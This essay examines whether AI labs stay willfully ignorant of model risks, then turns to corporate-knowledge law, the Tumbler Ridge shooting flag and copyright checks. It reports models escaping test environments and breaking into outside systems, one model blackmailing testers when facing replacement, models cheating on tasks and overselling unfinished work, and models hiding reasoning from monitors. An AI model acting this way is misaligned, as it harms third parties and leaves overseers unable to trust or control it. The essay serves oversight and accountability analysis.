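The first premise is true of only some results. A model that cheats on programming tasks is a worse product, so a lab that ignores the cheating may lose customers. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold unfinished work, played down problems and sometimes cheated on very hard tasks. The researcher expects this behaviour to improve fairly quickly where it is easy to notice and measure, but doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix it where it is hard to measure. If that is right, labs have the strongest incentive to stay ignorant of defects that customers wouldn't notice, such as an ability to help with weapons or a habit of behaving well only during tests.

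Ignorance also caused problems for OpenAI in 2026. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the hosting company, to cheat on an internal evaluation. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that by October, OpenAI had paused training twice in three months. A lab that foresees such trouble has a good reason to look for warning signs early, but a manager who has to release a model next month may still prefer not to find any.

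### How thoroughly do labs test?

Labs control most of their own testing, and a lab can run a test and still learn little from it. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a team that tries 100 runs will miss it about 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). With 3,000 runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 5 percent. Either team could report that it had tested for the behaviour and not found it, so readers need to know how many runs the team did. If the test measures an ability, they also need to know how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and what score would have worried them. Critics complain that labs often publish scores without explaining how they interpret them.

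Labs have sometimes released models without publishing a safety report at the same time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its report weeks later. Google called the first version experimental and said it had already tested it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a report, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report in August. These gaps made it harder for outsiders to judge the models, but they don't prove that the labs skipped testing. A lab that tested a model but didn't publish the results has actual knowledge of them.

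Thin reporting is also ambiguous evidence of willful blindness. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model had resorted to blackmail in a test where it faced replacement. The report spent about 30 pages on alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend) but only a few lines on the blackmail. Readers complained that they could not tell how serious it was, and Anthropic later published a separate study of such behaviour. Because Anthropic had run the test and published an embarrassing result, the thin reporting in this case is not evidence that it preferred not to know.

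The Redwood researcher found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less aligned in use than Anthropic's reports had led him to expect. One possible reason he gives is that he uses the models in unusual ways, on very long and difficult tasks. Another is that Anthropic may have relied too heavily on its own metrics and staff's experience. He thinks these two don't explain the whole gap, and that commercial incentives or other biases might account for the rest. Only that last possibility comes close to willful blindness, and even a commercial bias can exist without anyone deciding to avoid a particular fact.

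Labs also use models internally before releasing them, and may test them less at that stage. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Gioino reports that Chan also doubted whether the tests labs publish represent the conditions in which they use the models. Chan did not link missing safeguards to a specific incident, but OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled its safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said the Claude models that broke into three companies during its tests lacked the monitoring and classifiers it applies to its public models.

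A lab may turn off a safeguard to learn more about a model. To find out whether a model can hack a server, for example, the lab has to turn off the classifiers that would block the attempt, or it will measure the classifiers instead of the model. This reason applies less well to monitoring that only records what the model does, unless the lab worries that the model will behave differently if it notices the monitor. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends that companies, at a minimum, log all internal use of their frontier models and analyse the logs for signs of scheming, meaning that a model is secretly working against its developers. A lab that rejected such a plan because it feared what the logs would show would be a much better example of avoidance than one that had never set up the monitoring. Monitoring can also fail when it is in place. OpenAI's own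 report on the Hugging Face incident showed that the company's monitoring had not flagged what the agents were doing.

### What OpenAI found when it looked

Labs do publish damaging findings, which is the most direct evidence against the suspicion. OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face, and Gioino reports that it disclosed another escape in September 2026. It also admitted that its models had got into Australian government websites. The timeline of one of those breaches is unusually clear because the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

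In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces much of the company's account. The model had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into a non-public part of Australia's Medicare statistics service, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files while still looking for the answer. OpenAI says the model lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The company also says it found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

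Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses the released documents to date the breach to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that the company started because of the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, another 29 days later.

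OpenAI does not appear to have known about the breach during the first 54 days. Calling it willfully blind would require evidence that someone there thought such a break-in highly probable and chose not to check, and none has come to light. OpenAI may still have been negligent or reckless to give a model internet access without full safeguards. Once it had a strong reason to suspect further incidents, it searched a very large number of records for them, which a company that wanted to stay ignorant would not have done.

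OpenAI had actual knowledge by 12 August at the latest, so ignorance doesn't explain why it told no one in Australia for the next 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, but concedes that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The investigation does seem to have been unfinished. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. This discrepancy supports OpenAI's claim that the facts took time to establish, but it also weakens the case for waiting, since the agency received an incomplete account anyway.

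Other details look worse for OpenAI. It sent the email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and says Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may have known by then and kept quiet, or his staff may not have told him, which would mean OpenAI had a problem with how it passed on bad news. On 6 October, OpenAI conceded to Australian lawmakers that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

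These disclosures are weaker evidence about what labs do when nobody is watching. OpenAI started its review after an attack that Hugging Face had made public, so the review doesn't show what the company would have looked for unprompted. The company also may not have found or disclosed everything. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers recently discovered a May attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems.

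That discovery also limits the third premise. Although outsiders can't see that a lab never ran a test, they can sometimes see the consequences. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, it leaves traces on machines the lab doesn't control. A model's ability to help with a weapon leaves no such traces until somebody uses it, so outsiders depend much more on the lab to test for it.

### Evidence from inside the model

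Interpretability is a separate case, because a lab can have good reasons to distrust the results. But interpretability tools might reveal deception that never appears in a model's outputs, so a lab that suspects a model is deceptive and never uses them could be avoiding the truth.

In 2025, Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argued that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade many people. Suppose researchers build a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to estimate whether it is being deceptive. They offer the model a fake opportunity to escape, and the probe flags deception more often than usual, but the model does nothing wrong. On Redwood's view, even if the method had strong scientific support, this would not convince enough people to withdraw the model or take other expensive measures,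 because they would want to see behaviour they could recognize as bad.

Redwood still sees uses for the tools. Researchers could use a probe to search for an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, to compare training methods, or to decide how carefully to supervise a model at work. A lab could also commit in advance to take a certain step if a probe fires, so that nobody would need persuading at the time.

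Some researchers replied that few of them had the plan Redwood was criticising. They expect to use what they learn about a model's internals to produce behavioural evidence. For example, researchers studying an image classifier found that its representation of a great white shark had become mixed up with the stitching on a baseball. They pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, and the classifier labelled it a shark. Anyone can understand that result without knowing how the researchers got there. Similarly, if a deception probe fired, researchers could investigate until they either caught the model misbehaving or found that the probe was wrong. One of the researchers who replied worried that readers would take Redwood's argument as a reason to abandon such work.

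Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to disagree with Redwood more directly. He has argued that it is hard to rally support for dealing with deceptive models because nobody can catch them "red-handed" in their thoughts. That suggests he thinks evidence from a model's internals could persuade people on its own. Redwood's prediction seems more plausible for outsiders such as politicians, who would have to trust a method they can't check. The lab's own engineers can better judge how reliable a probe is, and might take its results seriously without a demonstration.

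If Redwood is right, a lab has less to gain by avoiding interpretability than by avoiding ordinary tests, because it could usually dismiss a suspicious interpretability result. But such a result can still matter under the willful blindness doctrine, because it could give the lab's staff a strong suspicion about one particular model, as a leaking package would for FedEx. If they then refused to run an affordable follow-up test, they could no longer blame their ignorance on the weakness of the first tool.

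The weakness of current interpretability tools is a good and honest reason not to rely on them. It becomes an excuse if a lab applies it selectively, for example by citing a clean probe reading in its safety report as evidence that a model is honest, then dismissing an alarming reading from the same probe as unreliable. That inconsistency would resemble Tantchev's uneven inspection of shipping containers, and a court might draw a similar inference from it. A lab that treats every reading as weak evidence, whether clean or alarming, is much harder to accuse of willful blindness.

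### Models that reveal less of their reasoning

Labs have relied more on the simpler method of reading the reasoning that models write down before they answer or act, but this is becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and can better control what their written reasoning shows when told to. In simulated tests, recent models were also better at escaping from weakly protected environments without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI tested whether models can hide parts of their reasoning on request, so its results don't show how often they do so in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the abstract of the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the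 properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than the team had anticipated.

AI labs can't claim they were never warned that their models could become harder to oversee. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues) called written reasoning a fragile opportunity for oversight and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the co-authors. AISI repeated the warning in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which lists what could make models harder to audit, monitor and investigate. That report is based partly on interviews with 25 experts, some of them at frontier developers.

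OpenAI has also published evidence against its own earlier optimism. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this limitation as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The November paper traced this partly to choices that developers make for other reasons. Better text prediction and certain design changes can let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both make a model better at controlling what it writes.

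A lab that makes these choices to get a more capable model is not avoiding knowledge merely because the model becomes harder to interpret. The *Model Penal Code* rule on existing facts also fits badly, because there may be no misbehaviour to discover at the time of training. If the lab foresees the loss of visibility and releases the model anyway, whether it was reckless depends on whether the risk was justified. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 although it was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. People can reasonably object to that decision, but the problem was public knowledge, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported it at the time.

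The case that a lab is avoiding knowledge would be stronger if the lab chose the less readable of two designs that performed equally well at the same cost. It would be stronger still if the lab already suspected that a model was misbehaving and trained it to write reasoning that a monitor wouldn't flag. Such training may teach a model to hide its bad reasoning instead of giving it up, leaving the lab with fewer alarms but not a safer model. If the lab's staff knew this and wanted fewer alarms anyway, they would resemble Luban's fox, who arranges his ignorance in advance. Under Sarch's wider reading, knowing that the training would preserve their ignorance might be enough.

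Labs may also be able to restore some of the lost visibility. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, which is high when someone who has read the reasoning can predict the output much better than someone who hasn't. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it doesn't directly reward the model for evading one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

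This research is new, so a lab that hasn't adopted the method isn't necessarily avoiding the truth. But if the method works cheaply on the largest models, labs will find it harder to describe unreadable reasoning as an unavoidable result of progress. O'Keefe and Winter argue that developers should not make their models more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise.

### Haste, cost and dangerous tests

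No public document shows an AI lab declining to test a model so that it could later deny knowing the result. The messages about Meta's lawyers come closest, but they concerned research on teenagers, not tests of AI models. The lack of such a document is only weak evidence that labs are innocent, because anyone who wrote one would try to keep it private, and a manager can leave a test off the schedule without writing anything down.

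Incomplete testing also has more ordinary explanations. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that computing costs were limiting their work just as the models' capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Incidents can also be hard to investigate afterward. Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records after the Hugging Face break-in "super, super unreliable". Haste, cost and weak methods could together explain most of the thin reports and late discoveries described above.

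The pattern of missing tests is at most suggestive evidence of whether a lab was rushed or was avoiding bad news. A rushed lab should cut corners on all its tests, including those that make its model look good, whereas a lab that fears bad news should cut them mainly where a bad result would harm the lab. But a lab that is short of computing power may also run the tests that attract customers first, without wishing to stay ignorant of the rest. Better evidence would come from records of a particular decision, showing, for example, who proposed a test, what it would have cost, what the staff expected it to find and what reason a manager gave for refusing it.

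Refusing to run a test can be the responsible choice. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents it was testing for hacking ability had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI has no model to sell, so it had little to gain from not knowing the results. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it planned before resuming the tests: restricting the agents' internet access, monitoring the tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. A lab that stops a test on safety grounds would be more believable if it also said what it would change and then resumed testing.

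## Does a company know what only its machines have recorded?

When an OpenAI model broke into Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026, the company's systems recorded its actions, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the break-in until August. An employee who said in July that no OpenAI model had hacked a government website would have been honest but wrong.

AI companies record far more than their staff can read, so more cases like this will arise. Whether the company "knew" in July matters because many reporting duties, damages and crimes depend on what a company knows. Existing legal rules all start from what some person knew.

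### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

English judges traditionally attributed to a company the thoughts of its "directing mind and will". Alcock notes in *Is It Time to Kill Off Hampshire Land?* that it became very unclear who, apart from controlling directors, qualified. The House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), which concerned a packet of washing powder, is a leading case.

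A Tesco shop in Northwich had advertised washing powder at a shilling off. When the discounted packets ran out, an assistant refilled the shelf with full-price ones and didn't tell the manager. The next morning the manager wrote "All special offers O.K." in the shop's record book without checking that shelf. A pensioner who had to pay full price complained, and Tesco was prosecuted. It had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. The judges held that the manager was another person, since he was four levels below the board and did not act as the company itself. Tesco won because it had trained and supervised him properly.

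An MP complained that nobody had expected a large company to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers", according to Hansard (1971). The offence in *Tesco* didn't require knowledge, but courts have used the same reasoning for crimes that do. In 2023, Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes such as fraud, so that senior managers can also make a company liable. Under the *Tesco* approach, if a junior engineer reads an alarming log and tells nobody, the company probably doesn't legally know about it. A company can therefore benefit if bad news never reaches its senior staff.

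American federal courts go further. Since 1909 they have held companies criminally liable for what ordinary employees do within the scope of their jobs, and they generally attribute those employees' knowledge to the company too. In a 1987 case, a court even added together what different employees knew. LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* recounts that a customer made 31 large cash withdrawals, each time using several checks, each for less than $10,000. The law required a report whenever a customer took out more than $10,000 in cash, and the bank filed none. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld the conviction.

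This "collective knowledge" doctrine stops a company from escaping liability by dividing its work into small pieces. But it can attribute to a company a conclusion that nobody there reached. If one employee knows that a dataset came from a certain website and another knows that the website hosts illegal images, neither has reason to worry about the dataset until they talk. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The court in the bank's case also relied on the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. That seems a better reason to blame the bank, because it concerns how the bank behaved and doesn't depend on combining what different employees knew.

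Directors have a separate duty to make sure that problems are reported to them. It comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors can breach the duty by making no attempt to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. Either breach requires bad faith. The directors in *Stone* won because their bank had a reasonable system, even though employees had failed to report suspicious transactions and the bank had paid $50 million in penalties.

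Shareholders did better in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after Blue Bell ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. They alleged that managers had received positive tests for listeria, but that the board had no procedure for hearing about food safety and never discussed the results. The court let the case proceed. The board of an AI lab that never asks what the lab's monitoring has found might face a similar claim. But that claim would concern whether the directors had tried to stay informed, and would not establish that the company knew any particular fact.

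### A line in a log

Suppose a classifier gives a file a 97 percent chance of being illegal and records the result in a log that nobody opens. No senior person knows about the file, so the company doesn't know about it under *Tesco*. No other employee knows about it either, so the company doesn't know under the American rule, and the collective knowledge doctrine has no employees' knowledge to combine. The directors may be in breach of their duty if they consciously ignored the whole monitoring system, but probably not because of one unread entry.

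Willful blindness fits better if someone knew that the log was filling up with serious warnings and chose not to open it. That person's suspicion and decision would matter, rather than the log entry itself. Treating every entry as something the company knew would go too far, because automated flags are often wrong, as Amazon's false positives showed.

Someone also has to decide how high a score must be before a person reviews the file. Raising the threshold from 80 to 95 percent leaves more flags unread. A manager might do this because reviewers are wasting time on false alarms, or because they keep finding things the company would have to report. The log would look the same in both cases, so a court would need to know why the manager changed the threshold.

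### Scoring what a company could find out

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* proposes a way to measure corporate knowledge without starting from people. Perrier borrows the concept of extended cognition from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if it functions as memory. If so, a company's databases and search tools might be part of its mind, and what it knows might depend on how quickly and reliably it can find things out.

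Perrier gives each procedure for checking a fact a score:

*s* = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*t*)

Here *T* is the expected time the check takes, *t* is a reference time that someone must choose to suit the context, and *e* is the total error rate. The score approaches 1 for a check that is fast and accurate, and 0 for one that is very slow or always wrong. If the procedure has several stages, their errors accumulate. A search, a summary and a verification step that each go wrong 5 percent of the time have a combined error rate of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, if the errors are independent.

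With a reference time of 100 hours, some invented checks would score as follows:

| Check | Time | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | 1 hour | 2% | 0.97 |
| Review of company messages by a language model | 10 hours | 5% | 0.86 |
| Slower automated scan | 100 hours | 2% | 0.49 |
| One person viewing five billion images at one second each | 1.4 million hours | 0% | 0.00007 |

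A company's score for a fact is the score of the best procedure available to it. Perrier matches these scores to legal categories. A company has constructive knowledge if it could have run a good enough check but didn't, and actual knowledge if it ran one. Perrier's example is a manufacturer whose monitoring software finds that a medical device is failing at twice the permitted rate. The definition doesn't require a person to read the result, so it would also cover the line in the log if the classifier were reliable enough. That would remove any advantage in leaving the log unopened, but it stretches the term "actual knowledge", which normally means that someone is aware of the fact.

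Perrier considers a company's deliberate refusal to run a check that scores close to 1 evidence of willful blindness. In one example, a regulator warns a financial firm that certain transactions may be attempts to evade sanctions. An employee could search for them in seconds, but a senior manager tells the compliance team to run no new screens until the next audit. In another, a data scientist spots a possible side effect in a drug trial, and her manager tells her not to chase "statistical ghosts". Perrier would also count switching off a search index that is known to contain incriminating data, or moving documents to where company searches can't reach them.

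### How easy is not how likely

The score measures how easily a company could have discovered a fact, whereas the two-part test in *Global-Tech* also requires that someone believed the fact was highly probable. An employer could search each employee's bag for a gun in a few seconds, but that doesn't make it likely that anyone has brought one to work. Perrier says that a willfully blind company must be aware of a high probability, but the formula doesn't include that probability. In both of Perrier's examples, the suspicion comes from a person, the regulator or the data scientist. The high score only makes it harder for the manager to claim that checking would have cost too much.

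If a company suspected nothing, the score also can't show which checks it should have run. Suppose the company could ask 10,000 questions about its data, each with a one-hour scan that scores 0.97. Running them all one after another would take 10,000 hours, and the whole set would score about 0.01. So the company could easily have found any one answer, but not all of them. After something goes wrong, the one scan that would have revealed the problem will look like an obvious omission. Perrier limits the measure to legally relevant facts, which helps, but a large company could still have thousands of those.

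The reference time can also decide the result. Perrier tested the idea with a toy simulation of two companies searching 62 invented documents, with a score of 0.7 as the threshold for knowledge. The company with keyword search found the right documents for two of the four questions, in about six seconds each, but scored only about 0.63. Those figures imply a reference time of about ten seconds. With a reference time of 100 hours, the same searches would score almost 1, and the company would count as knowing the answers.

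The score also depends on whether *T* is measured in clock hours or processor-hours. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues used to find text on biological weapons ran for about a day and a half on 80 processors. Ignoring its errors, it scores 0.74 if *T* is 36 hours, but 0.03 if *T* is 2,880 processor-hours. The run costs the same either way, so money might be a better measure for a company that can rent more processors.

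The error rate needs a clearer definition when the fact being sought is rare. Very few images on the web are illegal, so if *e* is the share of wrong answers, a program that labels every image "legal" without looking at it would be right almost every time. It would also take almost no time, so it would score nearly 1 while finding no illegal images. A court would need separate figures for how many illegal images a scanner misses and how many legal ones it wrongly flags.

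Another difficulty is that AI keeps making checks faster. A person checking ten million customer messages at a minute each would need about 167,000 hours, which scores 0.0006. If a language model can do it in ten hours with a 5 percent error rate, the score rises to 0.86. The company's conduct hasn't changed, but on Perrier's account it may now have constructive knowledge of whatever is in the messages. Perrier accepts this and thinks a board has a weaker excuse for not knowing something that a search could find in milliseconds than something that would take archivists months to find.

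That is reasonable for negligence, since the care people can expect from a company should rise as checking gets easier. It is less reasonable for willful blindness, because a check can become easier without anyone at the company becoming suspicious or deciding not to run it. It also gives companies a reason not to buy better search tools, because a company with good tools counts as knowing more. Perrier answers that a company can be at fault for falling far behind its industry. But being careless often costs a company less than having known, so it may still prefer the old tools.

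### Holding developers to their systems' own predictions

Another proposal, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), starts from what an AI system did. In its example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they aren't legal persons, and the user's general request doesn't show specific knowledge or willful blindness.

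Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use three observable features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it, without making the system a legal person. The goals it pursued would serve as a proxy for those people's intent, its predictions for their foresight, and its safeguards for the care they took. A diagram of who and what caused the harm would then help a court divide the blame among the developer, the company that deployed the system, the user and anyone else involved. If the agent had predicted that the copying might be illegal, the prediction could count as evidence that its developer should have foreseen the risk.

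This approach suits negligence and recklessness better than willful blindness. A prediction in an unread log is evidence that the developer could have foreseen the harm, not that anyone there did. Models also generate so many warnings that a plaintiff who searches them after an accident has a good chance of finding one that came true. A fair court would want to know how many similar warnings were not followed by harm. The approach could even discourage developers from building systems that record risks, much as the ruling in *Concord v. Anthropic* gave them a reason to worry about studying their guardrails. But Mukherjee and Chang also intend it to protect developers, who could cite a system's strong safeguards in their defense.

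### The flag before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police say 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected her account in June 2025, and people then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her, but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may not discuss the target,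 means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police today.

Other accounts suggest that the staff disagreed. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some employees wanted the company's leaders to notify the police. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that victims and their families have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company's investigators found a credible threat to real people and that their superiors overruled them. In the newest complaints, the plaintiffs blame the team of Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. Altman has apologized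 for not alerting the police.

On either version of events, OpenAI wasn't willfully blind to the messages on her first account, because its staff read them. The dispute is about what they concluded and what they should have done. Knowing what she wrote is also different from knowing that she would attack a school. In June 2025 she either had a plan or didn't, and the reviewers could have got that right or wrong, but they could only predict whether she would carry it out. OpenAI has a stronger argument in a separate lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, where it says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

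The decision-maker's seniority may matter less than the publicity about Lehane suggests. The families accuse OpenAI of negligence, and a company is normally responsible for its employees' carelessness whatever their rank. They also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooter, which normally requires knowledge, so for that claim a court might care more about what the investigators concluded and whom they told.

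Van Rootselaar's second account is closer to the case of the unread log. She opened it after the ban and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it discovered the account only after her name became public, although it had a system for detecting banned users who return. The plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), alleges that she continued the same conversations and that the company "again did nothing". OpenAI evidently could find the account once it had her name, but looking up one name is much easier than recognizing every banned user who returns. OpenAI had tried to do the harder task and failed, which may be evidence of negligence. To show willful blindness, the plaintiffs would need evidence that someone suspected she had returned and chose not to check, and none has become public.

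OpenAI asked the courts in December to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company also defended ChatGPT's behaviour, saying it had refused over 1,800 of her requests and urged her to seek professional help over 500 times. On Mukherjee and Chang's approach, those refusals could help either side. They are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but also that OpenAI's system had repeatedly treated her requests as unacceptable. How much they should have alarmed the company depends on how many concerned violence and whether anyone was responsible for noticing that one user had received so many.

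Solomon asked OpenAI to review messages it had flagged in the past year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, and said Altman had told him reassessments were already under way. OpenAI would have found it hard to justify refusing. It had just conceded that its old criteria had let through a case it would now refer to the police, so it had good reason to suspect they had let through others. Its systems had also already picked out the messages its staff needed to reread.

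## When is it reasonable not to look?

Some companies have better reasons not to check something than OpenAI would have had for refusing to reread its flagged messages. The check might be impossible or ruinously expensive, invade people's privacy, or reveal nothing even if done properly. Each reason is sometimes valid, but a company can also use it to excuse skipping a different check that would have worked.

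### Is the check impossible?

California's A.B. 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, was meant to help copyright owners learn whether AI developers had trained on their work. By May 2026, the bill required developers to document every registered work they knew they had used, make reasonable efforts to identify the rest, and record who owned each one.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill and told the state senate that the task was "fundamentally unworkable", partly because nobody can search the US Copyright Office's records in bulk (EFF, 2026). If a developer has downloaded two photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr, one may be registered and the other not, and the developer can't tell which from the files. The photographer may have registered hundreds of pictures as a group, with little information about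 each, or may register them after the developer has searched. EFF added that software companies can register code without making it public, and that only large companies could afford to attempt the task.

The bill's supporters replied that the technology already existed. In the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, wrote that companies have used digital fingerprints to match text, images, audio and video for 30 years. It also rejected developers' claim that they don't know what data they used, arguing that ordinary data engineering produces records of it. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told a hearing in June that he had published research in 2003 on finding near-identical files, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026).

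Both sides were largely right, because they were talking about different tasks. Matching software can find a particular picture in a dataset if someone supplies the picture or its fingerprint, but it can't identify the owner of a picture that nobody has asked about. Bauer-Kahan accepted this and dropped the list. Under the last version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), copyright owners would have sent developers the registration numbers of their works, and developers would have had 30 days to search in good faith for exact or similar copies. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), owners otherwise have to file a lawsuit to find out, which many artists can't afford.

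Opponents still had reasonable objections. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the hearing that a fingerprint loose enough to recognize an edited copy will also match some unrelated files. Other industry groups said developers clean and convert files before training, so the owner's fingerprint may no longer match. A developer could avoid that problem by computing fingerprints when it downloads the files. The bill went no further after August, when the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) listed it as held in committee.

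Developers may have caused some of the difficulty themselves. The California Legislature's analysis quotes a 2023 finding by Kevin Schaul and colleagues that many companies don't document their training data "even internally", for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted work. The quoted passage names no company, so it doesn't establish that any particular one did this. But a developer that kept no records in order to stay ignorant can't fairly use the lack of records as an excuse.

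Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who chaired the hearing, rejected the argument from scale. He said that if training on copyrighted work isn't fair use, committing the offense ten million times doesn't make it less criminal. That is a good answer to a developer that wants to escape liability, but it doesn't show that a developer with no way to check was willfully blind.

### Would looking invade people's privacy?

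Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars European governments from imposing any general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity (Arroyo Amayuelas, 2025, *Art 8 DSA No general monitoring or active fact-finding obligations*). Intermediaries are companies that carry other people's material, such as web hosts and social networks.

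In *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012), a Belgian music rights society asked a court to stop the social network Netlog from making songs in SABAM's catalogue available without permission, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of delay, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Netlog objected that it would have to filter everything its users posted, and the EU's highest court agreed that this went too far. The court was worried about users' privacy and about filters blocking lawful material by mistake, according to Stanford CIS (2019), a research centre on internet law. Courts may still order a service to look for specific content that someone has already identified.

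The EU protects private messages even more strictly. A platform that wants to scan them for child sexual abuse material needs an exemption from the EU's rules on confidential communications. After the exemption lapsed, the EU reinstated it until April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*. Scanning remains voluntary, and CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reports that encrypted services are exempt. A messaging company can therefore have an excellent reason not to read its users' messages.

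AI developers can't easily use this reason to justify not checking their training data. Article 8 limits what governments may demand, but doesn't stop a company from checking voluntarily. It also protects companies that carry other people's material, not developers that choose their own training data. Training on a scan of someone's passport without looking at it does nothing for that person's privacy. Software that finds and deletes such scans would intrude much less.

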